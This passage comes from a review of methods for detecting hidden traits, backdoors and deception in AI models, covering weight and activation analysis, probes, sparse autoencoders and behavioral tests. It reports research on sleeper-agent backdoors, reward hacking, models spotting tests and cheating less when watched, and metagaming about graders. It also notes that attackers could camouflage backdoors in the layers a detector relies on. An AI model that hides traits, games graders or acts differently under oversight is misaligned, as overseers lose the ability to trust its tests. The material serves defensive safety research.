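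û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖.

Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks the parts that vary most. The next step is to move a model's weights far along û and see which new topics appear in its output. With seven kinds of task, this revealed the teacher's favorite animal without specifying in advance what to look for.

The calculation produces a direction even when there is no hidden trait, so a person has to interpret the result. The calculation can also miss a trait that only some of the datasets pass on. Egan and colleagues consider such traits less dangerous because students would not inherit them reliably, but such a trait could still matter to a developer who happens to train on one of those datasets.

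### Environments and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. The model generates its own training examples during training, so the things to inspect beforehand are the environments (the tasks, tools and simulated surroundings) and the rewards (the rules, programs or judge models that assign scores).

Inspectors can look for rewards that encourage the wrong behavior, such as a coding task in which the model can edit the tests that grade its work. If a neural network controlling a diesel engine were rewarded for low emissions only on test cycles, anyone who read the reward rule could see the problem without examining the network. But reading a training environment doesn't show which shortcuts a model will discover, or what else it will learn from them. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that models that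 learned to exploit flawed rewards could become misaligned more broadly. Inspectors therefore also need to read what the model did during training.

Even those transcripts may look innocent. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, had small models write invented syllables or numbers and trained them on scores from a judge model that preferred one animal. The student never saw anything the judge wrote. For each prompt it produced eight answers, and the training method rescaled the judge's scores r₁ to r₈ to show how each answer compared with the others:

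Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ is the average score and σ the standard deviation. Let kᵢ measure how much more likely answer i would become if the student's preference shifted toward the judge's animal. One training step then changes that preference roughly in proportion to ΣAᵢkᵢ. If the judge even slightly favors strings that such a shift would make more likely, the student's preference drifts toward the judge's.

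This happened in 17 of 48 settings. The effects were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animals' names by a few percent. The students had fewer than 2 billion weights. Kim and Choi also found that judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers could pass on those tendencies. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. Measurements taken before training helped predict where transfer would occur.

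In half of the 48 settings, the judge's preference came from a system prompt stating that the judge loved the animal, and an inspector could read that prompt. In the other half, the preference was in the judge's weights, and an inspector could have read every task, answer and score without finding a mention of the animal.

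## Inspecting weights and activations

A preference hidden in a model's weights, such as a judge model's preference for one animal, may leave no trace in any text an inspector could read, but the weights must still differ from what they would be without it. Some methods look for that difference directly and need no inputs. Others run the model, and their results depend to varying degrees on which inputs the examiner chooses.

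### Weight statistics

The largest organized attempt to find backdoors in finished models was TrojAI, a program that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began in 2020. Research teams wrote software to identify networks with backdoors, called trojans in the program, and the organizers ran it on models the teams had not seen. One set of practice models contained 288 street-sign classifiers, half of which had trojans.

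With enough examples of this kind, an examiner can treat each model as a data point. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a method that learns a coefficient for each number taken from a model's weights. It then multiplies each number by its coefficient, adds up the results and flags models whose total is too high. The examiner doesn't need to know anything about the trigger or run the suspect model.

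Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models, when the examiner has a reference set of similar models. In large models, a trojan's traces become too faint to stand out statistically. Reference sets are also a problem for language models, because nobody has hundreds of comparable large models already known to be clean or trojaned.

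The methods also transferred poorly between kinds of AI. In a TrojAI round on networks that detect malicious PDF files, one team measured how strongly each part of an input influenced the output, and trained a classifier to recognize unusual patterns of influence. The classifier reached an AUROC of up to 0.99. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen model with a trojan scores higher than a randomly chosen one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But this approach may not suit tasks such as locating objects in a picture, where triggers don't usually produce such clear patterns.

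### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

An examiner who has an earlier version of the same model can subtract its weights from the new ones:

Δ = W_after − W_before.

Comparing the two versions cancels out everything they share and leaves only what the latest training changed. This makes a small modification much easier to see, but it can't reveal a flaw that was already in the earlier version.

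*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses such differences both to recover triggers and to answer the easier question of whether a backdoor exists. For detection, the method calculates how unusual the suspect model's changes are, in standard deviations, compared with those in clean fine-tuned models. It flags the suspect if the highest value in the scanned part of the network exceeds the highest value from a separate group of clean models.

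The first version of the test flagged two of six clean models. Both had been trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate (the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights), and they scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. The original false-alarm rate had been measured only on models trained with the same recipe. After the researchers rescaled each model's changes to a common size, the test flagged none of the six and still detected all 50 backdoored models in that experiment. Attempts to camouflage the backdoor did not lower the scores, because they did not alter layers 6 to 8, where the signal was strongest. An attacker who knew which layers the test relied on might camouflage those layers instead.

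Six clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. By the calculation behind the rule of three, zero false alarms in six models is compatible with a true rate of up to 39%.

### Scanners that reconstruct a trigger

Trigger inversion works backward from bad behavior to an input that would cause it. This requires running the model, so it isn't purely static, but the scanner finds its own inputs. For an image classifier, it looks for one small patch that turns any picture x into an example of some class t. Let m be a mask that marks which pixels to replace, p the replacement pattern, f the classifier and L its error when it fails to output t. The scanner chooses m and p to minimize the average over many pictures of

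L(f((1 − m)x + mp), t) + λ‖m‖.

The last term penalizes large patches. The scanner repeats the search for every class, and a class that needs an unusually small patch is suspicious.

Reese and colleagues describe trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, especially as the models grew, although it takes much more computation than weight analysis. It also found triggers that nobody had planted. Networks learn shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit some of these "natural trojans" in the same way as planted ones. Finding a working trigger therefore proves that a model has a weakness, but not that someone sabotaged it.

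Language models are harder to scan. A program can adjust a pixel gradually, but it has to swap words one at a time. It also has no short list of possible bad outputs to work backward from, and the trigger might be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. For these reasons, Reese and colleagues call the traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models.

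Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner that looks for backdoors in language models with public weights. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues explain the two findings behind it. Models with backdoors tend to memorize the poisoned examples they were trained on, so a scanner can get them to repeat parts of those examples. When a trigger is present, the model's word probabilities and attention (the mechanism that determines which earlier words influence the next one) show distinctive patterns. The scanner can therefore collect candidate phrases from the model's output and check which ones produce those patterns.

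*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the results on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. For backdoors that always produce the same output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, where the output varies, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models.

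| Method | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged | Highest false-alarm rate compatible with this (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, after rescaling | 50 of 50 | 0 of 6 | 39% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed outputs | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | 21% |

The scanner depends on the model repeating its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this premise on a model whose trigger was an attitude, an obsessive interest in a fictional world such as Harry Potter's. The researchers drew 512 short, unprompted samples from the model, and only one was related to the backdoor. At that rate, an examiner would need about 1,500 samples for a 95% chance of seeing a related one. Even that sample might not contain the trigger, since a passage can mention Harry Potter without sounding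 obsessed.

The same paper proposes scoring ordinary text by how much activations differ between models. In its tests, high-scoring text could point to the subject of the backdoor without triggering it. An auditor using this method doesn't have to guess the exact trigger, but the text collection must contain something close to it.

### How a probe works

Researchers who already know what they are looking for can train a probe. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built probes to find out whether Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model, internally distinguishes tests from real use. They built their most useful probe from pairs of nearly identical texts. Both texts in a pair contained a question about whether the model was being evaluated, followed by "yes" in one and "no" in the other.

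They ran the model on both texts and recorded the activations at the answer. If ā₊ is the average activation for the "test" answers in one layer and ā₋ the average for the "real use" answers, the probe is the direction from one to the other:

v = (ā₊ − ā₋) / ‖ā₊ − ā₋‖.

To score a new prompt with T tokens, they multiplied each token's activation aₜ by this direction and took the average:

score = (1/T) Σ v · aₜ.

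To classify prompts by their scores, Nguyen and colleagues chose the threshold that maximized the share of test prompts correctly flagged minus the share of real-use prompts wrongly flagged. They repeated the procedure for each of six training datasets at all 80 layers, which gave 480 probes, and kept the best probe for each dataset.

Those six had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.83 on prompts from a benchmark of models' knowledge about themselves. The simple yes-or-no probe scored 0.816 and worked best across other datasets. As controls, a random direction scored 0.517, prompt length alone scored 0.584, and a probe trained only on the difference between "yes" and "no", without any question about testing, scored 0.682. The real probe therefore detected something more than these cues, but its advantage over the third control was much smaller than its advantage over guessing. The researchers also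 chose the best probes and the threshold using the same benchmark, which probably inflates the scores somewhat.

Even a good probe shows only that the activations contain information about a property. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that probes detect correlations, so that information may not affect the model's behavior.

### Probes for deception

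The best-known early success involved "sleeper agents", Anthropic model organisms that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024 to behave well until a trigger appeared. The backdoors survived standard safety training, but later that year MacDiarmid and colleagues found that simple probes could detect when such a model was about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives their AUROC as above 0.99, even for probes whose training pairs contained no information about the trigger. An overseer may therefore be able to recognize that a model is about to misbehave without knowing the trigger, though only once the trigger has appeared.

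Deliberately trained backdoors may also be unusually easy to detect. Training that repeatedly switches a model between two sharply different kinds of behavior may create a clear internal signal that a naturally deceptive model would lack.

In 2025, researchers trained probes to detect strategic deception, in which a model misleads someone to achieve a goal. According to *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, these probes distinguished deceptive from honest answers with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 in realistic scenarios. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers, they caught 95% to 99% of deceptive ones. The paper also describes experiments on reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Probes found that these models had a strong internal tendency to refuse a harmful request, but that it collapsed partway through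 the reasoning.

These rates apply to the scenarios in which the researchers measured them. Nguyen and colleagues ran their evaluation-awareness probe on four sets of deception scenarios, and it classified the following shares as tests:

| Scenario set | Classified as a test |
|---|---|
| Insider trading | 100% |
| Sandbagging | 94% |
| Role-playing | 81% |
| AI liar | 37% |

In some of these sets, the conversations in which the model was deceptive also looked more like tests than those in which it was honest. A probe trained or scored on such sets might partly be detecting that a situation is artificial. If so, it would be worse at detecting deception in real use.

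Results from TrojAI give a rough idea of how much a change of data can weaken a defense. One team trained a network to compare the activations for a new image with those for a set of reference images, and to correct the new image's activations if it contained a trigger. Attacks still succeeded 18% of the time when the reference images came from the same source, and 29% of the time when they came from a different source. These were image classifiers, so the figures don't carry over to language models, but they come from a direct test of the same weakness.

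### When deception is rare

Suppose that a deception probe keeps its measured accuracy in real use, and that one answer in 10,000 is deceptive. Let π be the share of answers that are deceptive, s the share of those that the probe catches, and f the share of honest answers that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are real is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

Of a million answers, 100 are deceptive. With s = 95% and f = 1%, the probe catches 95 of them but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest answers, so only 95 of its 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are real. Raising s to 99% increases this only to 0.98%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

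A probe with these error rates can still be useful. It narrows a million answers to about 10,000 while keeping nearly all the deceptive ones, and a slower, more expensive check can then examine those 10,000. If a second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 90 deceptive and 100 honest answers would remain, so nearly half of the alarms would be correct. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because two probes trained on similar data might both flag a novelist's dialogue as a lie.

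Probes also take little compute, because they mostly need a single multiplication for each activation the model has already computed. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models cheat to get high scores, and the company has built probes that monitor for it in real time. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes", a technique he called simple and boring but effective.

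### Separating activations into features

A probe can find only a property that someone has labeled examples of. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to list the contents of an activation without labeled examples. Reading individual neurons doesn't work well because each often responds to several unrelated things. A model can represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. For example, two numbers can hold three features if the features point in directions 120 degrees apart and rarely occur together.

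The autoencoder converts an activation a into a much longer list of feature strengths, f, and then tries to rebuild a from it:

f = ReLU(Wa + b)

â = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ.

Each dᵢ is the direction that represents feature i. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to minimize

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second keeps most of the feature strengths at zero, so a few features must account for each activation. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and label the feature, often with help from a language model.

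*LLM Forensics* (2026), from researchers at Inria in Paris, applied this method to a harmless backdoor. Its models, with one billion and eight billion weights, continued English prompts in French or German when a fixed trigger was present. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it with almost no errors. However, the researchers found those features by using prompts that contained the trigger, which they already knew. An auditor without such prompts would see a long list of features and might not notice that one of them never became active.

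When researchers already know what they want to detect, sparse autoencoders often do worse than ordinary probes, according to several studies cited in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. The reconstruction always loses some of the original activation, and a feature label based on a few texts can be wrong about others. The main advantage of sparse autoencoders is that they can reveal properties nobody thought to look for.

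### Testing whether a feature causes behavior

Steering tests whether a direction in the activations affects what the model does. The researcher adds some amount α of the direction v while the model runs:

a′ = a + αv.

If v represents French, the model's output should become more French as α increases. The opposite experiment, ablation, removes any v that is present. A careful researcher also adds random vectors of the same size, because any large disturbance can change the output.

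In the language-switching models, different features detected the trigger, passed the signal on and tracked the language of the output. The features that best detected the trigger did not necessarily control the response to it. The researchers prevented the switch by ablating certain other features, and made the model switch without the trigger by adding some of them. An examiner who found and removed only the features that detected the trigger might therefore have left the behavior intact.

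Steering can also help explain what fine-tuning has changed. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers studied emergent misalignment, which training on insecure code can cause. They first looked for the features whose activity changed most during the training, then sampled many answers to test which of those features affected the behavior. The second step matters because a feature can change a great deal without contributing to the problem.

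A successful steering experiment proves that a direction can produce a behavior, but not that the model normally produces it that way, because a large steering strength α can push activations outside their usual range. Many features also have little effect when altered. Preliminary work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) suggests that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether altering it will change behavior.

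### Describing activations in words

Natural language autoencoders replace the list of features with a written description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that starts with two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn an activation into text, and the other learns to turn that text back into an activation. Training rewards both for making the rebuilt activation match the original, so the text has to carry information about the original.

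In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on, even though the training doesn't directly reward them for being true or readable. They could reveal facts that a model had inferred about a user but not mentioned, such as the user's occupation. They also helped automated auditors investigate models that researchers had deliberately misaligned, in some cases without access to the training data.

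A close reconstruction shows that the second copy can use the description, but a human reader might still misunderstand it. The description could include invented details that the second copy ignores, or the two copies could come to use a word in an unusual way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies in other ways, such as changing the prompt or using a different interpretability method.

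### How reliable can interpretability become?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in a 2025 essay that with a good enough view of a model's internals, developers might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and establish what dangerous knowledge the model has. Testers, by contrast, can learn that a jailbreak exists only by finding a prompt that works.

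The argument is especially appealing for models that recognize tests, because faking the computation behind an answer seems much harder than faking the answer. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, the safety research organization FAR.AI similarly argues that black-box monitoring can't detect knowledge that a model has but doesn't express, and that it requires a trusted monitor capable enough to supervise the model. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* goes further and treats internal evidence as necessary for any claim that a model has no hidden objective, although it doesn't consider current methods sufficient.

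In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) writes that he once accepted this argument but now thinks it holds the two kinds of evidence to different standards. Its proponents are right that behavior can mislead, but they assume that interpretability has no equally deep problems. Superposition and the errors in current tools rule out very confident conclusions, even about a model that isn't trying to hide anything. Showing that a model has no deceptive mechanism is particularly hard, because a researcher who finds none may have missed one, and nobody knows whether understanding 99% of the model would be enough. Nanda doubts that any current line of research will produce safeguards for superintelligent systems with something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe.

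He also thinks that black-box methods have more potential than their critics believe. For example, researchers can edit a model's written reasoning so that the model seems to have concluded it isn't being tested, or they can question many copies separately and look for contradictions. Interpretability is still worthwhile as one layer among several, because its errors can differ from those of the other layers.

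One reader of the post objected that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. Nanda replied that the unexplained part might remain in the exact values of features that seemed to make sense. Another reader thought that research models make black-box methods look better than they are. Developers work hard to make released models sound friendly and honest, so asking a released model directly about hidden goals may reveal less than asking a research model. Internal signals would then have an advantage, but they can also become unreliable if training or an attacker optimizes against the detector.

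Since then, two leading interpretability teams have turned to more practical work. In December 2025, Nanda and his colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now choose specific safety problems and measure whether their methods help. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, where simple steering had been more useful than complex methods.

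A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts, but it now focuses on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 18 months. Its priorities include detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behavior. It also continues basic research on how models think and how training generalizes.

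Lindsey argues that monitoring activations has become more urgent because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This weakens one of the black-box methods that Nanda found most promising in 2025. It also leaves fewer alternatives when probes or autoencoders fail, without making those tools more accurate.

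## Behavioral tests and models that recognize them

Nobody can yet reliably read a model's intentions from its weights or activations, so developers still judge models mainly by what they do in tests. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide to designing such tests, calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means it scored better on a set of evaluations somebody built. These evaluations measure how inclined a model is to cause or contribute to harm. The prompts include both plainly dangerous requests and innocent but risky ones, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. Anthropic uses the results to decide whether to release a model, which safeguards to add and what to work on in the next round of training.

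### How developers test models

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) groups the company's methods into "static evals", the study of behavior during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. Static evals are fixed sets of prompts. Despite the name, they are behavioral tests, because they require running the model.

OpenAI uses a fixed set of prompts to measure how well its models follow its Model Spec. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. If the grader was right, a failure on a fixed prompt proves that the model can give that bad answer, and the developer can run the same prompt on the next model to see whether the fault remains. A model that passes could still fail on another try or a different prompt. The overall score predicts behavior in real use only if the prompts resemble what users ask, but designers often choose prompts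 because they are difficult.

A clean red-teaming result is only as informative as the search behind it, and Anthropic has tried to measure how good its own search is. Its bug bounty program pays outsiders for jailbreaks, and in February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal method that finds them at least as well as the program's hundreds of participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it compared an automated system with the bounties it had run that year on its biological weapons classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests and answers) and declared the goal met in October. A clean result from that system is therefore better evidence than one from a searcher of unknown skill, though it doesn't rule out a jailbreak that a state-backed team could find.

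A failure in an automated audit proves that some sequence of events leads the model to misbehave, but real users might never produce that sequence, so the failure is weak evidence of how often the misbehavior will occur. A pass covers only what the auditing agent tried. For example, when Petri was not given the politician's name, it never elicited the loyalty that Lamerton and Roger had planted.

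Developers can also replay real traffic by having a new model write the next reply in conversations that users had with an older one. A failure shows that the new model goes wrong in a situation that arose in real use. If there are no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate for traffic of the same kind, which is 0.003% after 100,000 clean replies.

Outside testers have often received only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage comes too late for some of the most severe risks, which may arise while a company's own staff use earlier versions.

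### Recognizing a test and noticing one

Discussions of evaluation awareness often conflate three things: being able to recognize a test when asked, recognizing one unprompted, and behaving differently as a result. A model that can recognize a test when asked may never do so unprompted, and a model that does may not change its behavior.

Researchers measure how well a model recognizes tests by showing it records of conversations and asking whether each came from a test. In 2025 Needham and colleagues did this with 1,000 records from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for human judges. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work. It labeled at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of the records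 from real use. In its explanations, it mostly cited obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mislabeled largely involved users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork. Santos-Grueiro's impossibility theorem would not apply to tests that a model could not distinguish from real use, but tests with such obvious cues are far from meeting that condition.

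To find out whether a model notices tests without being asked, researchers have another model read its reasoning. Williams and colleagues counted statements that the situation was an alignment test. They also counted metagaming, a broader category covering any reasoning about graders, rewards or oversight that are outside the scenario's story.

| Measurement on GPT-5.2 | Alignment tests | Real use |
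|---|---|---|
| Labels the record as a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| States in its reasoning that this is an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Reasons about graders or oversight | 61.9–76.0% | 0.12% |

The model could therefore recognize nearly all the alignment tests, but it said so in at most about a quarter of them. In capability tests, such as mathematics and programming problems, it never mentioned an alignment test, though it easily classified the records as tests when asked.

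### Reasoning about graders

Metagaming is a term from tabletop games, where it means choosing a move using knowledge that the character wouldn't have. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) prefer to study metagaming rather than evaluation awareness because it can be impossible to say what a model believes about its situation. Models often use "evaluation" and "training" interchangeably or change their minds about which one they are in. But a model that follows an instruction because a monitor might catch a violation is reasoning about oversight, whether it is being trained, evaluated or deployed. In one scenario, the instructions forbade using code for calculations, and the model decided to comply after working out that someone could see any code it ran.

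Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined OpenAI's o3 at successive points during capability-focused reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Over that period, the share of alignment-test samples containing a statement that the scenario was an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the training contained no alignment scenarios. Metagaming rose in both alignment and capability tests. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase, which also appeared in a scenario where the length of the reasoning hardly changed. The model also began to search its surroundings for a grader. A likely explanation is that guessing what a grader rewards helps a model score well on almost any task, so training unintentionally strengthens the habit.

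The model's reasoning about the evaluation also depended on the consequences of its score. In one scenario, the model learned that a high score on a set of questions would block its deployment; in a variant, a low score would. Reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only in the original scenario, where the model had a reason to underperform. An auditor who measured awareness using only the variant would have missed the increase.

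Safety training then had mixed effects. In an impossible programming task, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples. In the scenario that penalized high scores, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a scenario about falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. After that drop, Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had only stopped writing down its reasoning about graders.

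Stated awareness is therefore best treated as a lower bound on how often a model notices a test. A model doesn't have to write down everything that affects its answer, and training that penalizes suspicious-looking reasoning can teach it to write less of this down. Monitors can also misread what a model writes. Over training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was judging it, and the researchers needed extensive manual review to spot them. A monitor can also wrongly count an ambiguous remark about ethics as awareness, so the lower bound holds only if someone has checked the flagged cases.

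Successive models have recognized tests at higher rates. In 10% to 15% of Anthropic's behavioral audits in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, scored Kimi K2.6 at 60% for evaluation awareness. Anthropic now also looks for awareness in activations, where the share of audit conversations showing it rose from 32% for Claude Opus 5 to 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2. These figures come from different tests and definitions, so they don't show whether Kimi K2.6 recognizes tests more often than Claude does.

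### Whether awareness changes behavior

Researchers measure the effect of test awareness by giving a model the same task with different framings. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (November 2026) added one line to a honeypot, a scenario that tempts a model to misbehave, to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

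The experiment took a couple of days and used the change of wording that had seemed most revealing in earlier work, so it is weak evidence about other situations. But it suggests that Fable 5.2's good score on the benchmark that the honeypot came from may reflect an ability to spot honeypots more than greater honesty. The model cheated in about 10% of runs on that benchmark, compared with 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best. Yet when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, it exploited the flaws. One control task isn't enough to confirm this explanation.

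Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six made the right decision less often in OpenAI's tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its score, but telling it the test's correct purpose raised the score and telling it a false purpose lowered it. The gap between tests and real work was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning.

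This fits a case that Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe, in which a model correctly identifies an alignment test but concludes that the way to pass is to obey every instruction, including dangerous ones. In 2025 Xiong and colleagues found a similar effect when they rewrote test prompts to look more like ordinary requests, which reduced deceptive answers by about 25% on average. So testers can't assume that real behavior is worse than the test results by some fixed amount, and they need to know the direction of the effect as well as its size.

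Suppose a model notices a share q of the tests, misbehaves at rate m_N in those, and misbehaves at rate m_U in the rest. The rate that testers observe is

m_test = q·m_N + (1 − q)·m_U.

If the tests it fails to notice are otherwise like the ones it notices, m_U is the rate to expect when the model thinks nobody is testing it. Since m_N can't be negative,

m_U ≤ m_test / (1 − q).

If a model misbehaves in 1% of tests and recognizes 27% of them as tests, its rate of misbehavior when unaware is at most 1.4%, so the results are nearly as informative as they seemed. If it recognizes 99%, the limit is 100%, and the results rule out nothing. A developer who only knows how often the model *states* that it is in a test can't tell these two cases apart.

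Developers rarely publish enough to make the correction. Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives a figure for how common awareness was, but cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the report gives little or no information about which way awareness changed the model's behavior, or by how much. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between behavior in tests and in real use, which avoids having to measure awareness. But this requires data from real use, which aren't available for a new model until people have started using it.

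### More realistic tests

If models recognize tests by their cues, testers can try to remove the cues. Ivanov built a set of alignment tests called LURE for this purpose and reports that they were indistinguishable from production data. Such results cover only the models tested, and a later model may notice cues that earlier ones missed.

Another approach is to build tests from real failures. After incidents with a new model that worked on tasks for long periods, OpenAI paused its use inside the company and turned the failures into adversarial tests. It wanted the tests to match real tasks in both length and content. Improving the model's scores on these tests also made it behave more safely in use, which is evidence that the tests measured the right thing.

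However, a developer who turns each failure into a test, and then trains until the model passes, may also be teaching it to recognize tests. Anthropic found that one set of artificial scenarios closely resembled some it had used to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model's stated awareness of being tested on that set rose from 20% to 80% over the later stages of training. Keeping some tests out of training would at least show whether the improvement carries over to them.

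### Deployment simulation

OpenAI's deployment simulation is the most thoroughly measured attempt at realism. Let Y be the model now in use and X its proposed replacement. The testers:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with Y, with identifying information removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have X write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
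4. Use a fixed grader to measure how often each kind of misbehavior, c, occurs. This rate, r_c(X → Y), is the forecast of r_c(X), the rate after release.
5. Run the same grader on real traffic once X is in use, and compare.

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, including sexual content that OpenAI prohibits and lies about tool use. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the measurements from real use, although those forecasts used a method they had changed after the model's release. They made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

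They compared the method with two others. One uses "challenging prompts", real prompts that had previously made a model misbehave. The other assumes nothing will change from the previous model.

| Forecast | Compared with | Result for deployment simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether misbehavior will rise or fall, for kinds of prohibited content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | Challenging prompts | Right 92% of the time, against 54% |
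| GPT-5.4's rate, prohibited content | Challenging prompts | Better in 6 of 9 categories |
| GPT-5.4's rate, all misbehavior | No change | Better in 11 of 20 categories |
| GPT-5.4's rate, misbehavior that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | No change | Better in 8 of 11 categories |

The 92% figure covers only categories with a large change, and nobody knows which those are until after the release. When Williams and colleagues included the categories for which there were no challenging prompts, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On their preregistered measure of overall accuracy, it did no better for GPT-5.4 than assuming no change. That assumption was hard to beat because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, but assuming no change can never predict an increase.

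OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

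To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the prompts were the same, so any difference from its real rate had to come from the simulated surroundings, which accounted for most of the largest errors. If the surroundings had been simulated perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

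Calculator hacking is also the only evidence that the method can find new kinds of misbehavior. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers later showed that an automated search of the simulated replies would have found it before release. Because this test was retrospective and the behavior was fairly common, the result is weak evidence that the method would find subtler problems.

When asked, GPT-5.2 couldn't tell the simulated conversations from real ones, though a more capable model might. It labeled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones, and all three measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real traffic.

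### Replaying the work of agents

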